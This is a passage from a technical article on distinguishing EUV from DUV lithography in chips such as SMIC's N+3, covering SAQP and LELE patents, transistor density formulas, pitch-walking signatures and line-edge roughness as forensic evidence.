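SMIC filed its own patent application in China in October 2024 and later in the United States. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by Chen (who publishes as chentfred), works through its steps. The stated target is a minimum pitch of 24 nm. Because SAQP restricts the layout, SMIC proposes dividing a layer into two kinds of zone. SAQP would make the dense zones, and LELE would make looser ones with pitches down to 38 nm, where designers could vary widths and gaps more freely.

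Several of the masks would do work in both zones at once:

1. One mask prints the mandrels for the SAQP zone.
2. Another prints the first set of trenches in the LELE zone.
3. The next defines the second set of trenches there, and also opens the places in the SAQP zone where lines should be blocked. Ions fired into those places make them resist etching.
4. A further mask cuts some of the lines defined by the first spacers, along with parts of the LELE zone.
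5. The last blocks parts of the gaps between the second spacers, and again parts of the LELE zone.

Chen calculates that the SAQP zone alone would need up to five masks, so the flexible zones add none. He believes SMIC mainly wanted to give designers more freedom, not to raise density. Even so, a cell with five signal wires at this pitch would be 156 nm tall, within the range TSMC uses for its 3 nm and 2 nm generations.

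In another article, *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, Chen uses SiCarrier's patent to work out how to make a layer at 28 nm pitch with three DUV masks. The method depends on design rules that keep breaks in the wires from falling too close together. In *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, he suggests that the same method could make wires that turn corners, with three masks or at worst four. This depends partly on the first print having reasonably sharp corners, which might take an additional exposure. Chen presents the use of the method for wires that turn corners as a proposal and doesn't claim that a factory has done it.

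In all of these schemes, DUV can print the first pattern in a single exposure, because its pitch is four times the final one: 84 nm for Huawei's, 96 nm for SMIC's and 112 nm for the SiCarrier example. The difficulty is in then keeping two generations of spacers even and placing the cuts across a whole wafer with few failures. A patent application for such a method doesn't have to show how many of the resulting chips work.

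The evidence that DUV can produce a given pitch therefore weakens as the pitch gets finer. Manufacturers have shipped fins at 27 nm and, very likely, wires at 30 nm. Researchers have made fins at 22.5 nm (*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density*). For wires at 21 to 24 nm there are patent applications and Chen's calculations, and for 19 nm there is only the arithmetic.

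A 24 nm wire pitch in a future Huawei processor would be weak evidence that the chip was made with EUV. TSMC has shipped wires about that fine on a process with EUV, and no manufacturer has publicly shown them in a shipped logic chip made with DUV alone. But since 2024, SMIC has been describing how to reach exactly that pitch with DUV.

SMIC's next step doesn't have to be that large either. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible successor to N+3 in which M1 shrinks from 38 to 36 nm and M2 from 40 to about 35 nm. Both layers would then need SAQP instead of SADP. For the generation after that, they imagine SMIC moving power delivery to the back of the chip, as Intel did, and relaxing M0 to about 34 nm, which would make the finest wires coarser even though the chip was more advanced.

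### Transistor density and node names

Transistor density is weaker evidence than pitch because much of it depends on how engineers arrange the circuit. The usual measure, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted, is a calculation from two common logic cells. One is a small gate with four transistors, and the other is a flip-flop, a storage cell, with 32. The small gate counts for 60% of the result and the flip-flop for 40%. On most recent processes the two cells are 3 and 19 gate pitches wide, according to Angstronomics, so for a gate pitch G and a cell height H:

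density = 0.6 × 4 / (3 × G × H) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × G × H) ≈ 1.47 / (G × H)

The pitch of the wires doesn't appear in the formula, although it does limit how short a cell can be. Neither does the wavelength of the light. These are the results for five processes, in millions of transistors per square millimetre:

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Density | Any EUV layers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
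| TSMC N7 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 90.6 | No |
| Intel 10 nm | 272 nm | 54 nm | 100.3 | No |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 | Yes |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 | None known |
| TSMC N5 | 210 nm | 51 nm | 137.6 | Yes |

N6 comes out 19% denser than N7 with the same cell height and gate pitch, entirely because it needs less space between neighbouring cells. N7 separates them with two dummy gates, which makes every cell one gate pitch wider than in the formula above, while N6 needs only the space of one. N+3 is denser than N6 because its cells are 5% shorter, partly because the contact to each gate sits directly above the working transistor instead of off to one side. Ahmad and Wagner's hypothetical successor to N+3 would match N5's density of 137.8 without using EUV.

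Published densities can also be badly wrong. For years people credited N5 with about 171 million transistors per square millimetre, because they had multiplied the density of TSMC's 7 nm process by the improvement TSMC advertised. Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, averaged only 134 million. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* described this as 78% of the theoretical density. Angstronomics later measured the cells and found that the theoretical figure was wrong. TSMC had based its advertised improvement on the area of a complete processor core, which designers can make smaller by accepting a lower speed.

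Stacking makes density figures even harder to interpret. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic and divide the total number of transistors by the area of the package, so its reported density can rise without any line getting finer. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that a sharp jump in its roadmap in 2031 could come from a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or tighter patterning with DUV.

Names such as "5 nm" are even weaker evidence, since each company picks its own. Of TSMC's three 7 nm processes, N7 and N7P used only DUV, while N7+ used EUV for four layers. Samsung's 5 nm process kept the wire and fin pitches of its 7 nm process. Notebookcheck called the Kirin 9030 a 5 nm-class chip, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed its process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reported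 from the same teardown that the process still falls short of other companies' 5 nm processes.

A manufacturer's announcement can mislead even when it mentions EUV. Samsung said it had introduced EUV with the 7 nm process used for its Exynos 9825 phone processor. TechInsights took that chip apart and found little difference from Samsung's 8 nm process, which used DUV, according to its *Samsung Exynos 990 7nm EUV Process Analysis*. It found what it called the "true" 7 nm process, with 27 nm fins, only in the later Exynos 990. The similarity doesn't prove that the Exynos 9825 contained no EUV layers. Samsung could have switched a few layers to EUV while keeping the old dimensions, much as TSMC did with N6, and comparing pitches would not have revealed the change.

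## What marks does multipatterning leave in the spacing of lines?

Multipatterning can leave the gaps between lines unequal even when their average spacing, the pitch, is exact, because different process steps set different gaps. This unevenness, called pitch walking, repeats every few lines. An analyst who finds it can often work out how many patterning steps the factory used, even at a pitch that several methods could have produced.

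### Which step sets which gap

In SADP, the factory prints mandrels of width m at pitch P and coats them with a film of thickness s, which forms spacers on their sides. Removing the mandrels leaves two kinds of gap between the spacers. The gap where a mandrel stood is m wide. The gap between two neighbouring mandrels is P − m − 2s wide, because it also held two spacers.

Suppose P is 80 nm and both m and s are 20 nm. Every gap is then 20 nm and the final pitch is 40 nm. If the factory prints the mandrels 2 nm too wide, the gaps become 22 and 18 nm, alternating across the whole layer. The average pitch is still 40 nm.

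LELE can produce the same gaps for a different reason. The factory makes two sets of lines of width w, each at pitch P, and should place the second set halfway between the lines of the first. If it misses by an overlay error e, every second line shifts, and the gaps alternate between P/2 − w + e and P/2 − w − e. With P at 80 nm, w at 20 nm and an error of 2 nm, the gaps are again 22 and 18 nm. You can't tell this layer from the SADP one by the gaps alone. The line widths may help, because one film sets the width of every SADP spacer, while LELE uses separate exposures and etches that can give its two sets slightly different widths.

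Three interleaved exposures, which DUV could use to reach a pitch of about 30 nm, would give a pattern that repeats every three lines.

SAQP starts like SADP. The first round leaves spacers of thickness s1, with gaps that alternate between m and P − m − 2·s1. These spacers then act as mandrels for a second film of thickness s2. Two of the new spacers stand in each existing gap and narrow it by 2·s2. When the factory removes the first spacers, each one leaves a new gap of width s1.

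| Method | Width of final lines | Gaps in order | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|---|
| LELE | w | P/2 − w + e, P/2 − w − e | 2 lines |
| SADP | s | m, P − m − 2s | 2 lines |
| SAQP | s2 | s1, m − 2·s2, s1, P − m − 2·s1 − 2·s2 | 4 lines |

The four SAQP gaps and the four lines between them always add up to P. The next table shows an example printed at 128 nm pitch, with 48 nm mandrels and both films 16 nm thick, which gives a final pitch of 32 nm.

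| Error | Line width | Four gaps in order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 nm | 16, 16, 16, 16 nm |
| Mandrel 2 nm too wide | 16 nm | 16, 18, 16, 14 nm |
| First spacer 1 nm too thick | 16 nm | 17, 16, 17, 14 nm |
| Second spacer 1 nm too thick | 17 nm | 16, 14, 16, 14 nm |

In the last row the gaps repeat every two lines, although the factory used quadruple patterning. The second and fourth gaps make the difference between a period of four and a period of two, and subtracting one from the other gives

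(m − 2·s2) − (P − m − 2·s1 − 2·s2) = 2(m + s1) − P

The thickness of the second spacer doesn't affect the difference between the two gaps, so an error there can never produce a period of four. An error in the mandrel or the first spacer changes that difference by twice the error, so a mandrel 2 nm too wide makes the gaps differ by 4 nm. Mandrel and first-spacer errors can also cancel. If the mandrel is 1 nm too narrow and the first spacer 1 nm too thick, the gaps are 17, 15, 17 and 15 nm.

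### Uneven wires and their electrical effects

The formulas assume that the spacers mark where the lines will go, as they do for fins. When the spacers instead mark the insulation between copper wires, the "lines" in the formulas are strips of insulation and the "gaps" are wires. A mandrel 2 nm too wide then gives wires of 16, 18, 16 and 14 nm, with a uniform 16 nm of insulation between them. An analyst who measured only the insulation would miss the error.

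This arrangement dates back to at least 2010, when Nanowerk described copper wires at 40 nm pitch that imec made from a pattern printed at 80 nm pitch, using spacers to control the width of the insulation. The Kirin 9030's M0 wires, which Ahmad and Wagner reported as alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm wide, have this kind of unequal width.

Comparing the widths of the wires and the insulation can also help tell SADP from LELE. In SADP, when the spacer becomes the insulation, the wires vary in width and the insulation stays even. In LELE, an overlay error shifts whole trenches, so the insulation alternates between wide and narrow while the wires can all keep the same width. A layer may show both kinds of variation, for instance if the two LELE exposures also print different widths, so the comparison works best when one is clearly larger than the other.

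Wires of unequal width differ in resistance, which is inversely proportional to cross-section. By that rule, a 14 nm wire has about 29% more resistance than an 18 nm wire of the same height and material. The real difference is probably larger, because electrons in very thin wires scatter off the surfaces. In tests of ruthenium wires at imec, Delie, Decoster and colleagues (2025) measured average resistances of 524 ohms per micrometre at 18 nm pitch and 656 at 16 nm, an increase of 25% (*MP16/18 Integration in Ru Semi-Damascene*). The narrower wires were 8 nm wide, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec showcases scalable 16nm Ru interconnects*. If the others were about 9 nm wide and equally tall, the difference in cross-section alone would account for only half of that increase.

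Capacitance, which slows signals and lets neighbouring wires disturb each other, depends on the gap between wires. In the LELE example, each wire has one gap of 18 nm and one of 22 nm. If each pair of facing sidewalls behaves like two parallel plates, the capacitance to the nearer neighbour is 11% higher than across a 20 nm gap. The wider gap on the other side nearly offsets this, so the total for both sides rises by only 1%.

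The effect on transistors is partly mechanical. Rossoni, Brozek and Kovacs-Vajna (2026), in *Impact of the Gate and Fin Space Variation on Stress Modulation*, studied a 7 nm process that uses SAQP for the fins and SADP for the gates. They measured the current in test transistors drawn with deliberately altered spacing. A 7% change in fin pitch, about 2 nm, changed the current by roughly 2% in n-type transistors and 1% in p-type, the two kinds that logic circuits combine. Reducing gate spacing by 8% had a much larger effect, lowering the current by 13% in n-type and 11% in p-type transistors. A narrower gap between gates leaves less room for the source and drain, the regions at either end of the transistor. These regions press or pull on the silicon between them, which changes how easily current flows.

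An analyst could hardly use these electrical effects to detect pitch walking on a bought chip, because the experiment needed eight copies of each transistor and a layout the researchers had designed themselves. But pitch walking harms electrical performance, so every factory has a reason to make its gaps equal, which leaves less unevenness for a teardown to find.

### How large is pitch walking in practice?

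X-ray scattering has given some of the most precise measurements of line spacing. A regular row of lines scatters X-rays into narrow peaks, and the spacing of the peaks depends on the distance over which the row repeats. At 32 nm pitch, the row repeats every 32 nm if all the gaps are equal, but every 128 nm if the pattern of gaps repeats every four lines. In the second case, faint extra peaks appear at quarter steps between the main ones, and their brightness indicates how unequal the gaps are.

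NIST and Intel used this method in 2015 on a custom sample with lines 12 nm wide, made by quartering the printed pitch. The spacing deviated from 32 nm by less than 0.5 nm, so two gaps could differ by at most about 1 nm. The researchers measured the deviations to within 0.1 nm, which required a synchrotron more than a kilometre around.

In *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019), Pflüger, Kline and colleagues studied what happens when the process drifts. Their sample was printed at 128 nm pitch, as in the worked example, and ended up as a row of lines at 32 nm pitch. The factory had varied the focus and exposure across the wafer to make the mandrels too narrow in some test areas and too wide in others. At a synchrotron in Berlin, the researchers sent X-rays across each area at an angle of about one degree and compared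 the extra peaks with simulations in which the second and fourth gaps differed by 0 to 10 nm.

Their uncertainty was under 0.5 nm where the pitch walking was smallest and about 2 nm where it was largest. The results were also higher than those from X-rays sent straight through the wafer. Pflüger and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model, in which only the gaps changed. In the real sample, the widths and heights of the lines had changed too, which made the extra peaks brighter.

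X-rays at such a shallow angle illuminate a strip about 9 mm long, and each test area was filled with identical lines. The lower layers of a processor have no uniform area that large, because cuts and wide power wires interrupt the pattern. A teardown laboratory would therefore have to use micrographs or an imaging method such as X-ray ptychography.

Factories can measure spacing more quickly with scatterometry, which shines light on a row of lines and fits a model to what comes back. Gunay-Demirkol, Altamirano Sanchez and colleagues (2016), in *Innovative scatterometry approach for self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) process control*, used it to measure pitch walking after the final fin etch of a 7 nm process. But according to *SAQP pitch walk metrology using single target metrology* (2017), scatterometry on a regular array can't measure the second and fourth gaps independently, because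 a sequence of 16, 18, 16, 14 becomes 16, 14, 16, 18 if one starts counting two gaps later. For the same reason, a teardown analyst looking at the middle of such a row can learn how large the mandrel error was but not whether the mandrel was too wide or too narrow. The number of patterning steps is the same in either case.

### How factories even out the gaps

In SADP, the factory can make the two gaps equal by adjusting only the exposure dose. The gaps are equal when m = P/2 − s, and changing the dose changes m, as *Co-optimization of exposure dose and etch process for SAQP pitch walk control* explains. In SAQP, equal gaps require both m + s1 = P/2 and s1 = m − 2·s2. Changing the dose alone can meet one condition while breaking the other, so factories also have to adjust the etching or the films.

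In *Advanced process control loop for SAQP pitch walk*, Ren, Mani and colleagues (2020) combined all three kinds of adjustment for a 5 nm logic process. They used a model to predict the pitch walking and checked it against wafer data. They also included the overlay error of the later exposures used to cut away unwanted fins, because the cut can also destroy a wanted fin that stands too far from its intended place.

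According to Semiconductor Digest, imec's 2016 specification for lines 7 nm wide at pitches of 18 to 24 nm allowed the width to vary by only 0.5 nm (three standard deviations). If a factory controlled its mandrels equally well and made no other error, the second and fourth gaps would differ by no more than about 1 nm. For SAQP wires at 32 nm pitch, Vincent, Lariviere and colleagues used simulation and process control to find a way to keep failures below 1% (*Virtual fabrication and advanced process control improve yield for SAQP process assessment*).

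SMIC works on such controls too. Its engineers Zhang, Ji and colleagues described an automatic system that adjusts film deposition and fin etching within SAQP. Their work addressed the width and profile of the fins, not the separate problem of pitch walking, but SMIC's errors may still be too small to see.

Figures for commercial chips are scarce. Rossoni and colleagues, for example, reported percentages instead of raw measurements to protect the foundry's confidential data. They say that in processes that use spacers, spacing varies much more than fin width or gate length, mainly because of errors in mandrel width. The research results suggest that differences in spacing would be about 1 nm or less in a well-run process and could reach several nanometres when the process drifts.

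### When the pattern is there

A spacing pattern that repeats every four lines is strong evidence of quadruple patterning if it continues over many lines and appears in more than one place. In SAQP, an ordinary error in a single dimension produces this pattern. A single exposure of evenly spaced lines has no comparable mechanism for making every fourth gap narrower.

An analyst needs a fairly long row of lines to detect the difference in spacing. With a random error of 1 nm per gap, establishing a 1 nm difference between two groups of gaps took at least 18 gaps in each group. In SAQP, each of the two groups being compared contains only one gap in four, so the row must have at least 72 gaps, which is 2.3 µm at 32 nm pitch.

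Finished chips rarely have 72 fins in an unbroken row, because the factory removes many of them. The analyst can still compare the positions of the remaining fins with an even grid. If the mandrels are 2 nm too wide, the fins shift from the grid by −1, −1, +1 and +1 nm, and then the sequence repeats. Because the fins in each pair shift together, the error can be undetectable within a transistor. If a two-fin transistor uses the fins on either side of one first spacer, the gap between them is s1, which mandrel errors don't change, but the distance to the next pair does change. Working out which grid positions the remaining fins occupy is itself difficult, and Ahmad and Wagner needed both logic and memory blocks to do it for SMIC's N+3.

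The depth of the trenches can provide supporting evidence. Pflüger and colleagues note that when such lines serve as a mask for etching fins, small differences in spacing can cause large differences in etch depth. If the depth of the trenches between fins varies in the same pattern as the width of the gaps, measurement error is unlikely to explain either variation.

Some repeating inequalities in line spacing have causes other than multipatterning. An exposure slightly out of focus can shift lines relative to each other when the pattern isn't symmetrical, even with EUV, according to a SemiWiki article about a six-track logic cell. Logic cells commonly have asymmetrical patterns, with wide power wires at the edges and thin signal wires between them. The inequality repeats from cell to cell, so it could be mistaken for pitch walking in a micrograph that shows only a short stretch of lines.

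Fins are better evidence than wires because the fin grid can continue beneath cells of different kinds. If uneven spacing repeats at the same interval while the cells above it change, it is unlikely to come from their layout. In wiring, the mandrels may follow the cell, so spacing errors from a defocused single exposure and from an imperfect SAQP process could repeat over the same distance. Mixed methods are harder still to identify. SMIC's patent application for combining SAQP and LELE, which chentfred analysed, would give neighbouring zones of one layer different repeating patterns of spacing.

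### When the pattern is missing

Failing to find a period of four is only weak evidence of a single exposure. The factory may have controlled the process well, two errors may have cancelled, or the only error may have been in the second spacer. The sample may also have been too small. Establishing a difference of 0.5 nm would take 288 gaps, which stretch over 9 µm.

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a laboratory's test finds the pattern in 60% of SAQP layers and, by mistake, in 5% of single-exposure layers. A positive result then multiplies the odds of SAQP by 60/5, or 12, while a negative result multiplies the odds of a single exposure by only 95/40, or about 2.4. Better process control lowers the 60%, which makes a negative result even weaker evidence.

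This asymmetry makes a hidden EUV machine harder to detect. At a pitch of 32 nm, standard EUV can print the lines in a single exposure and DUV can't, so proof of a single exposure would be close to proof of EUV. But that proof would have to come from the absence of pitch walking, which is weaker evidence than its presence. A clear period of four at 32 nm is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the factory did not print those lines directly with EUV. The factory could still have had an EUV machine. Intel, for example, very probably used SAQP for the M0 wires of Intel 4 while using EUV on other layers.

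### EUV can leave the same marks

The spacing formulas contain no wavelength, so EUV is subject to the same errors as DUV once it needs spacers or a second exposure. Montero, Buccheri and colleagues (2024) studied wires at 21 nm pitch made with EUV and SADP at imec. They varied the width of the printed lines and the thickness of the spacers to find the combination with the least pitch walking, roughness and defects. A DUV factory has to balance the same two dimensions, m and s.

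The materials may not identify the lithography either. *Self-aligned blocking integration demonstration for critical sub-30-nm pitch Mx level patterning* describes an EUV version of SADP with silicon nitride mandrels and silicon dioxide spacers carried over from an earlier DUV process at 40 nm pitch. Delie and colleagues made their ruthenium wires using EUV with SADP, and Hermans, Decoster and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling 0.33NA EUV lithography patterning towards MP16 SADP semi-damascene metallization*, worked towards the same 16 nm pitch with standard EUV optics.

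A two-line rhythm has several possible explanations, and the pitch can rule some of them out. At 40 nm, the rhythm fits DUV with SADP or LELE. EUV with a second patterning step could leave the same rhythm, but a factory with EUV would have little need for that step at 40 nm. At 21 nm, the rhythm could come from SADP, which requires a print at 42 nm that only EUV can provide. It could also come from SAQP starting with a DUV print at 84 nm, if the only error is in the second spacer. A four-line rhythm at 21 nm would point more clearly to DUV, because a factory with EUV could reach that pitch with one round of spacers and would gain little from a second.

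High NA machines make evenly spaced lines ambiguous evidence at these pitches too. Perfectly even lines at 20 nm pitch could come from well-controlled SAQP with DUV, well-controlled SADP with standard EUV, or a single High NA exposure like the one in Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography* (2025).

If a factory uses EUV only to cut lines it made with DUV and spacers, the gaps between the lines will show ordinary DUV pitch walking. Any trace of the EUV exposure would be at the ends of the lines, where the cuts fall.

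## Do rough edges and random defects give EUV away?

Roughness and random defects depend on the wavelength of the light, which does not appear in the formulas for line spacing. No wire or fin has perfectly straight edges, and occasionally a small feature fails to print. Chance contributes to both faults, and contributes more with EUV. After exposure, however, the factory etches, coats and fills the pattern, and each step changes the roughness that a teardown laboratory sees.

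### Why chance matters more with EUV

Light arrives as separate photons, which land at random. If small patches of resist absorb N photons on average, the number varies from patch to patch with a standard deviation of about √N. This variation is called shot noise.

An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts of energy, 14 times as much as a DUV photon, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024). Lithographers measure dose as energy per area, so a given dose of EUV contains 14 times fewer photons than the same dose of DUV. For example, a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 290 DUV photons to each square nanometre, but only about 20 EUV photons. EUV resists absorb roughly 1% of the light per nanometre of depth, so at this dose a cube of resist 5 nm on a side absorbs about 25 photons, give or take 5, which is a variation of 20%. If the cube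 absorbed the same energy from DUV light, it would absorb about 350 photons and the variation would be 5%.

The resist's chemistry adds to the randomness. A DUV photon changes a resist molecule directly, but an EUV photon has far more energy than the roughly 5 electronvolts that bind the molecule, as *Simulation assisted separation of stochastic effects in EUV lithography* points out, so it acts almost entirely through electrons. It knocks one electron loose, which frees many slower ones, and these trigger reactions a short distance away. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) describes the resulting blur as one of the basic limits on making transistors smaller. The resist's molecules also lie at random positions, according to *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024).

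Mack (2019), in *Metrics for stochastic scaling in EUV lithography*, worked out how these effects combine. In the most common resists, exposure creates acid, and the acid makes the resist soluble. As long as only a small share of the acid-forming molecules has reacted, his result simplifies to:

edge roughness ∝ (1 / sharpness of the image) × √(1 / absorbed photons + 1 / acid molecules)

If each absorbed photon yields about one acid molecule, the resist contributes as much variance as the light. Both contributions shrink as the dose rises, so roughness varies inversely with the square root of the dose. A factory can halve the roughness by quadrupling the dose, but each wafer then takes longer to expose. The gain eventually stops because the acid-forming molecules run out.

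The dose is therefore a commercial choice, and it differs between factories that use the same model of machine. It also depends on other parts of the process. In 2026 imec reported that adding oxygen while baking a metal-oxide resist after exposure reduces the dose the resist needs.

### How to measure a rough edge

Line-edge roughness (LER) is the standard deviation of an edge's position from a straight line. Line-width roughness (LWR) is the standard deviation of the line's width along its length. Many papers report three times these values (3σ), so a reader has to check which convention each paper uses before comparing figures.

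Two edges can have the same LER even if one varies slowly over hundreds of nanometres and the other varies every few, because LER is only a standard deviation. Engineers therefore also plot the roughness spectrum, or power spectral density, which divides the variance among slow and fast variations. For a typical edge, the spectrum is flat for slow variations and drops for fast ones. The point where it starts to drop gives the correlation length, roughly the distance beyond which two points on an edge are unrelated.

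The length of the wire limits what an analyst can learn about its roughness. If points more than 20 nm apart are unrelated, 1 µm of edge contains about 50 independent points, enough to estimate the LER to within about 10%. A wire 200 nm long gives only ten points and is too short to show how the edge varies over longer distances.

Noise in the microscope image makes every edge look rougher than it is. The variances add:

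measured² = true² + noise²

Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, estimated the image noise from the highest frequencies of the roughness spectrum, where there is almost no real roughness, and subtracted it. This requires unfiltered images, because smoothing removes the high-frequency noise used for the estimate. A teardown laboratory can get less noisy images than the factory because it images metal, which tolerates a stronger electron beam than soft resist does. Factories keep the beam weak because it shrinks the resist, and they accept the noise.

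### Why the two edges of a spacer move together

A line's width depends on both of its edges, so LWR depends on whether they deviate in the same direction:

LWR² = σL² + σR² − 2ρσLσR

Here σL and σR are the roughness of the left and right edges, and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if the edges vary independently and 1 if they move in step. If each edge has a roughness of 1 nm, the LWR is 1.41 nm when ρ = 0 and 0.63 nm when ρ = 0.8.

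A single exposure forms the two edges of a line largely independently. But a spacer has an even thickness, so where the mandrel's edge bulges by 1 nm, both faces of the spacer shift by about 1 nm in the same direction, and the spacer's width hardly changes.

If both edges are equally rough, an analyst can work backwards from the measured values:

ρ = 1 − LWR² / (2 × LER²)

Dupuy, Pargon and colleagues (2015), in *Spectral analysis of the line-width and line-edge roughness transfer*, measured roughness after each step of SADP. They used an electron beam to draw mandrels at 80 nm pitch in resist and ended with silicon lines 20 nm wide at 40 nm pitch. In the fresh resist, LER was 4.4 nm and LWR 6.3 nm (3σ), which gives a correlation of almost zero between the two edges of a line. In the finished silicon, LER was 2.3 nm and LWR 2.4 nm, which gives a correlation of 0.46.

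Raley and colleagues used SAQP to reduce the pitch of a DUV print from 120 nm to 30 nm. After the last etch into a hard mask, LER was 10.5% of the line width and LWR about 6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.84 between the two edges of a line. If the lines were 15 nm wide, LER would be 1.6 nm and LWR 0.9 nm.

The two results differ a lot, even though the technique is basically the same. Some slow variation in width survived in the silicon lines. Dupuy and colleagues suggest that the film did not follow the mandrel perfectly or that the etches added roughness.

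### What etching and metal filling change

Neither study measured filled wires. Siew, Stucchi and colleagues (2011) examined edge correlation in such structures, together with the reliability of the insulation, at 40 nm pitch in *Line edge roughness (LER) correlation and dielectric reliability with spacer-defined double patterning*. The formula gives a rough idea of how much disturbance the correlation can survive in a finished chip.

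The factory lines each wire's trench with a thin barrier film, fills it with copper and polishes off the excess. The copper takes the shape of the trench, so filling alone should not disturb the edges much. But etching the trench can roughen each wall separately, and so can damage done when the laboratory removes layers. Suppose the edges start with an LER of 1 nm and a correlation of 0.8, and later steps add independent roughness to each edge.

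| Roughness added to each edge | LER | LWR | LWR / LER | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 nm | 0.63 nm | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 nm | 1.12 nm | 0.95 nm | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1 nm | 1.41 nm | 1.55 nm | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 nm | 2.24 nm | 2.90 nm | 1.30 | 0.16 |

LWR / LER is always 1.41 for independent edges, so the spacer's trace becomes harder to detect as the ratio approaches that value. The trace is still fairly clear when the added roughness equals the original, and mostly gone when the added roughness is twice as large. Image noise has the same effect as real roughness in this table. Raley and colleagues found that noise inflated LWR by up to 62% during SAQP but LER by no more than 24%. An analyst who doesn't correct for noise can therefore mistake a spacer-defined line for a directly printed one.

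Etching can also smooth an edge. In Raley and colleagues' EUV lines at 40 nm pitch, it reduced LER by 15% and LWR by 22%. At 30 nm pitch, it removed fast variations but added slower ones, and both LER and LWR rose. They attributed this to the tall, narrow shape of the layers being etched. Stress in a hard mask can make lines wiggle in a similar way after DUV and SADP, so a bump in the roughness spectrum may be better evidence of the etch than of the light used. Depositing films smooths edges too. In the simulations in *Predicting LER and LWR in SAQP with 3D virtual fabrication*, etching and deposition both reduced fast variations, but deposition was much better at reducing slow ones.

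SMIC engineers Zheng, Han and Zhang (2019) reported in *The Line Roughness Improvement in Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning* that plasma etching affects roughness more in multipatterning than in single patterning, and proposed nitrogen and argon plasma treatments to smooth the lines. Unusually smooth wires in an SMIC chip could simply be the result of such a treatment.

### EUV and DUV lines at the same pitch

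Raley and colleagues made the most useful direct comparison. They produced lines with EUV and with DUV at the same or nearly the same pitch, etched them into a hard mask, and corrected the measurements for noise. They did not publish the exposure doses, so it is hard to know how typical their EUV results are.

| Final pitch | Method | Edge roughness (LER) | Variation in line width | Variation in space width |
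|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | One EUV exposure | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| 40 nm | DUV with SADP | Higher | Much lower | Higher |
| 30 nm | One EUV exposure | No clear difference | Highest | Higher than with SAQP |
| 28 nm | EUV with SADP | No clear difference | Low | Higher than with SAQP |
| 30 nm | DUV with SAQP | No clear difference, perhaps slightly lower | Low | Lowest |

At 40 nm pitch, EUV produced the smoother edges, and at 30 nm the methods produced similar roughness, although shot noise might be expected to make EUV edges rougher. The extra processing in SADP and SAQP changes the edges enough to offset or even reverse the effect of the difference in photons.

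The choice of resist can matter far more than these differences. *Lithographic performance of ZEP520A and mr-PosEBR resists* (2017) reports an LER of about 1.5 nm (one standard deviation) for one resist under EUV, and cites more than 6 nm for another resist in earlier work. These were research materials, so the range in factories is probably narrower. Factories also aim for similar roughness whichever light they use, because rough wires shorten the life of the insulation between them. Raley and colleagues give a limit of 8 to 10% of the line width for the slow variations. On the published evidence, edge roughness does not distinguish EUV from DUV, so an LER figure for a single chip of unknown origin is of little use.

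Width variation is more informative. Spacers reduced it sharply at both pitches, and an analyst can compare lines with spaces in the same image, so differences in resist and overall roughness matter less. But the EUV lines made with SADP also had low width variation. Uniform widths are therefore evidence of spacers, but they don't show which light printed the mandrels.

A more detailed comparison might reveal something about the light. Spacers usually mark the insulation between wires, so the strips of insulation should have even widths. The wires fill the gaps, most of which lie between two spacers whose edges vary independently. In SAQP, however, every second gap is where one of the first spacers stood, so both its edges follow that spacer. Geometry therefore predicts three different patterns.

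| Method | Strips of insulation | Wires |
|---|---|---|
| One exposure, or LELE | Uneven | All uneven |
| SADP | Even | All uneven |
| SAQP | Even | Every second wire even |

"Even" here refers to how constant the width is along one strip or wire, which is separate from pitch walking.

Raley and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. In their SAQP sample the spacers marked the lines, so the spaces correspond to the wires in the table. If half the spaces vary by 6%, like the lines, and the other half have independent edges and so vary by 15% (1.41 × 10.5%), the overall variation is about 11%, close to the 12% or so they measured.

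At a pitch of 28 or 30 nm, the SADP pattern would be a sign of EUV because its mandrels would have a pitch of 56 or 60 nm, too fine for one DUV exposure. It wouldn't be proof, since a factory could still print such mandrels with two interleaved DUV exposures. The analyst would also have to show that no second set of wires had even widths, which rough etching could have hidden. The SAQP pattern is safer evidence because added roughness tends to erase it, and no ordinary step after a single exposure would create it.

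### Missing holes, bridges and breaks

Roughness consists of many small deviations. Occasionally a deviation is so large that the feature fails, which engineers call a stochastic defect. A hole for a vertical connection (a via) may not open or may merge with its neighbour. A line may break, or a thread of leftover material may bridge two lines.

Recent EUV measurements put these failures at around one in a million in difficult patterns. Chen's *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* discusses a 2025 imec experiment on holes 22 nm wide at 40 nm pitch, meant to represent a 3 nm process. Changing the dose shifted the balance between missing and merged holes. Even at the best compromise, which Chen puts at about 89 millijoules per square centimetre, the rate was around one in a million. He also cites a 2025 paper from Samsung and ASML with similar rates,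 in which the failure probability varied a hundredfold between patterns under the same conditions.

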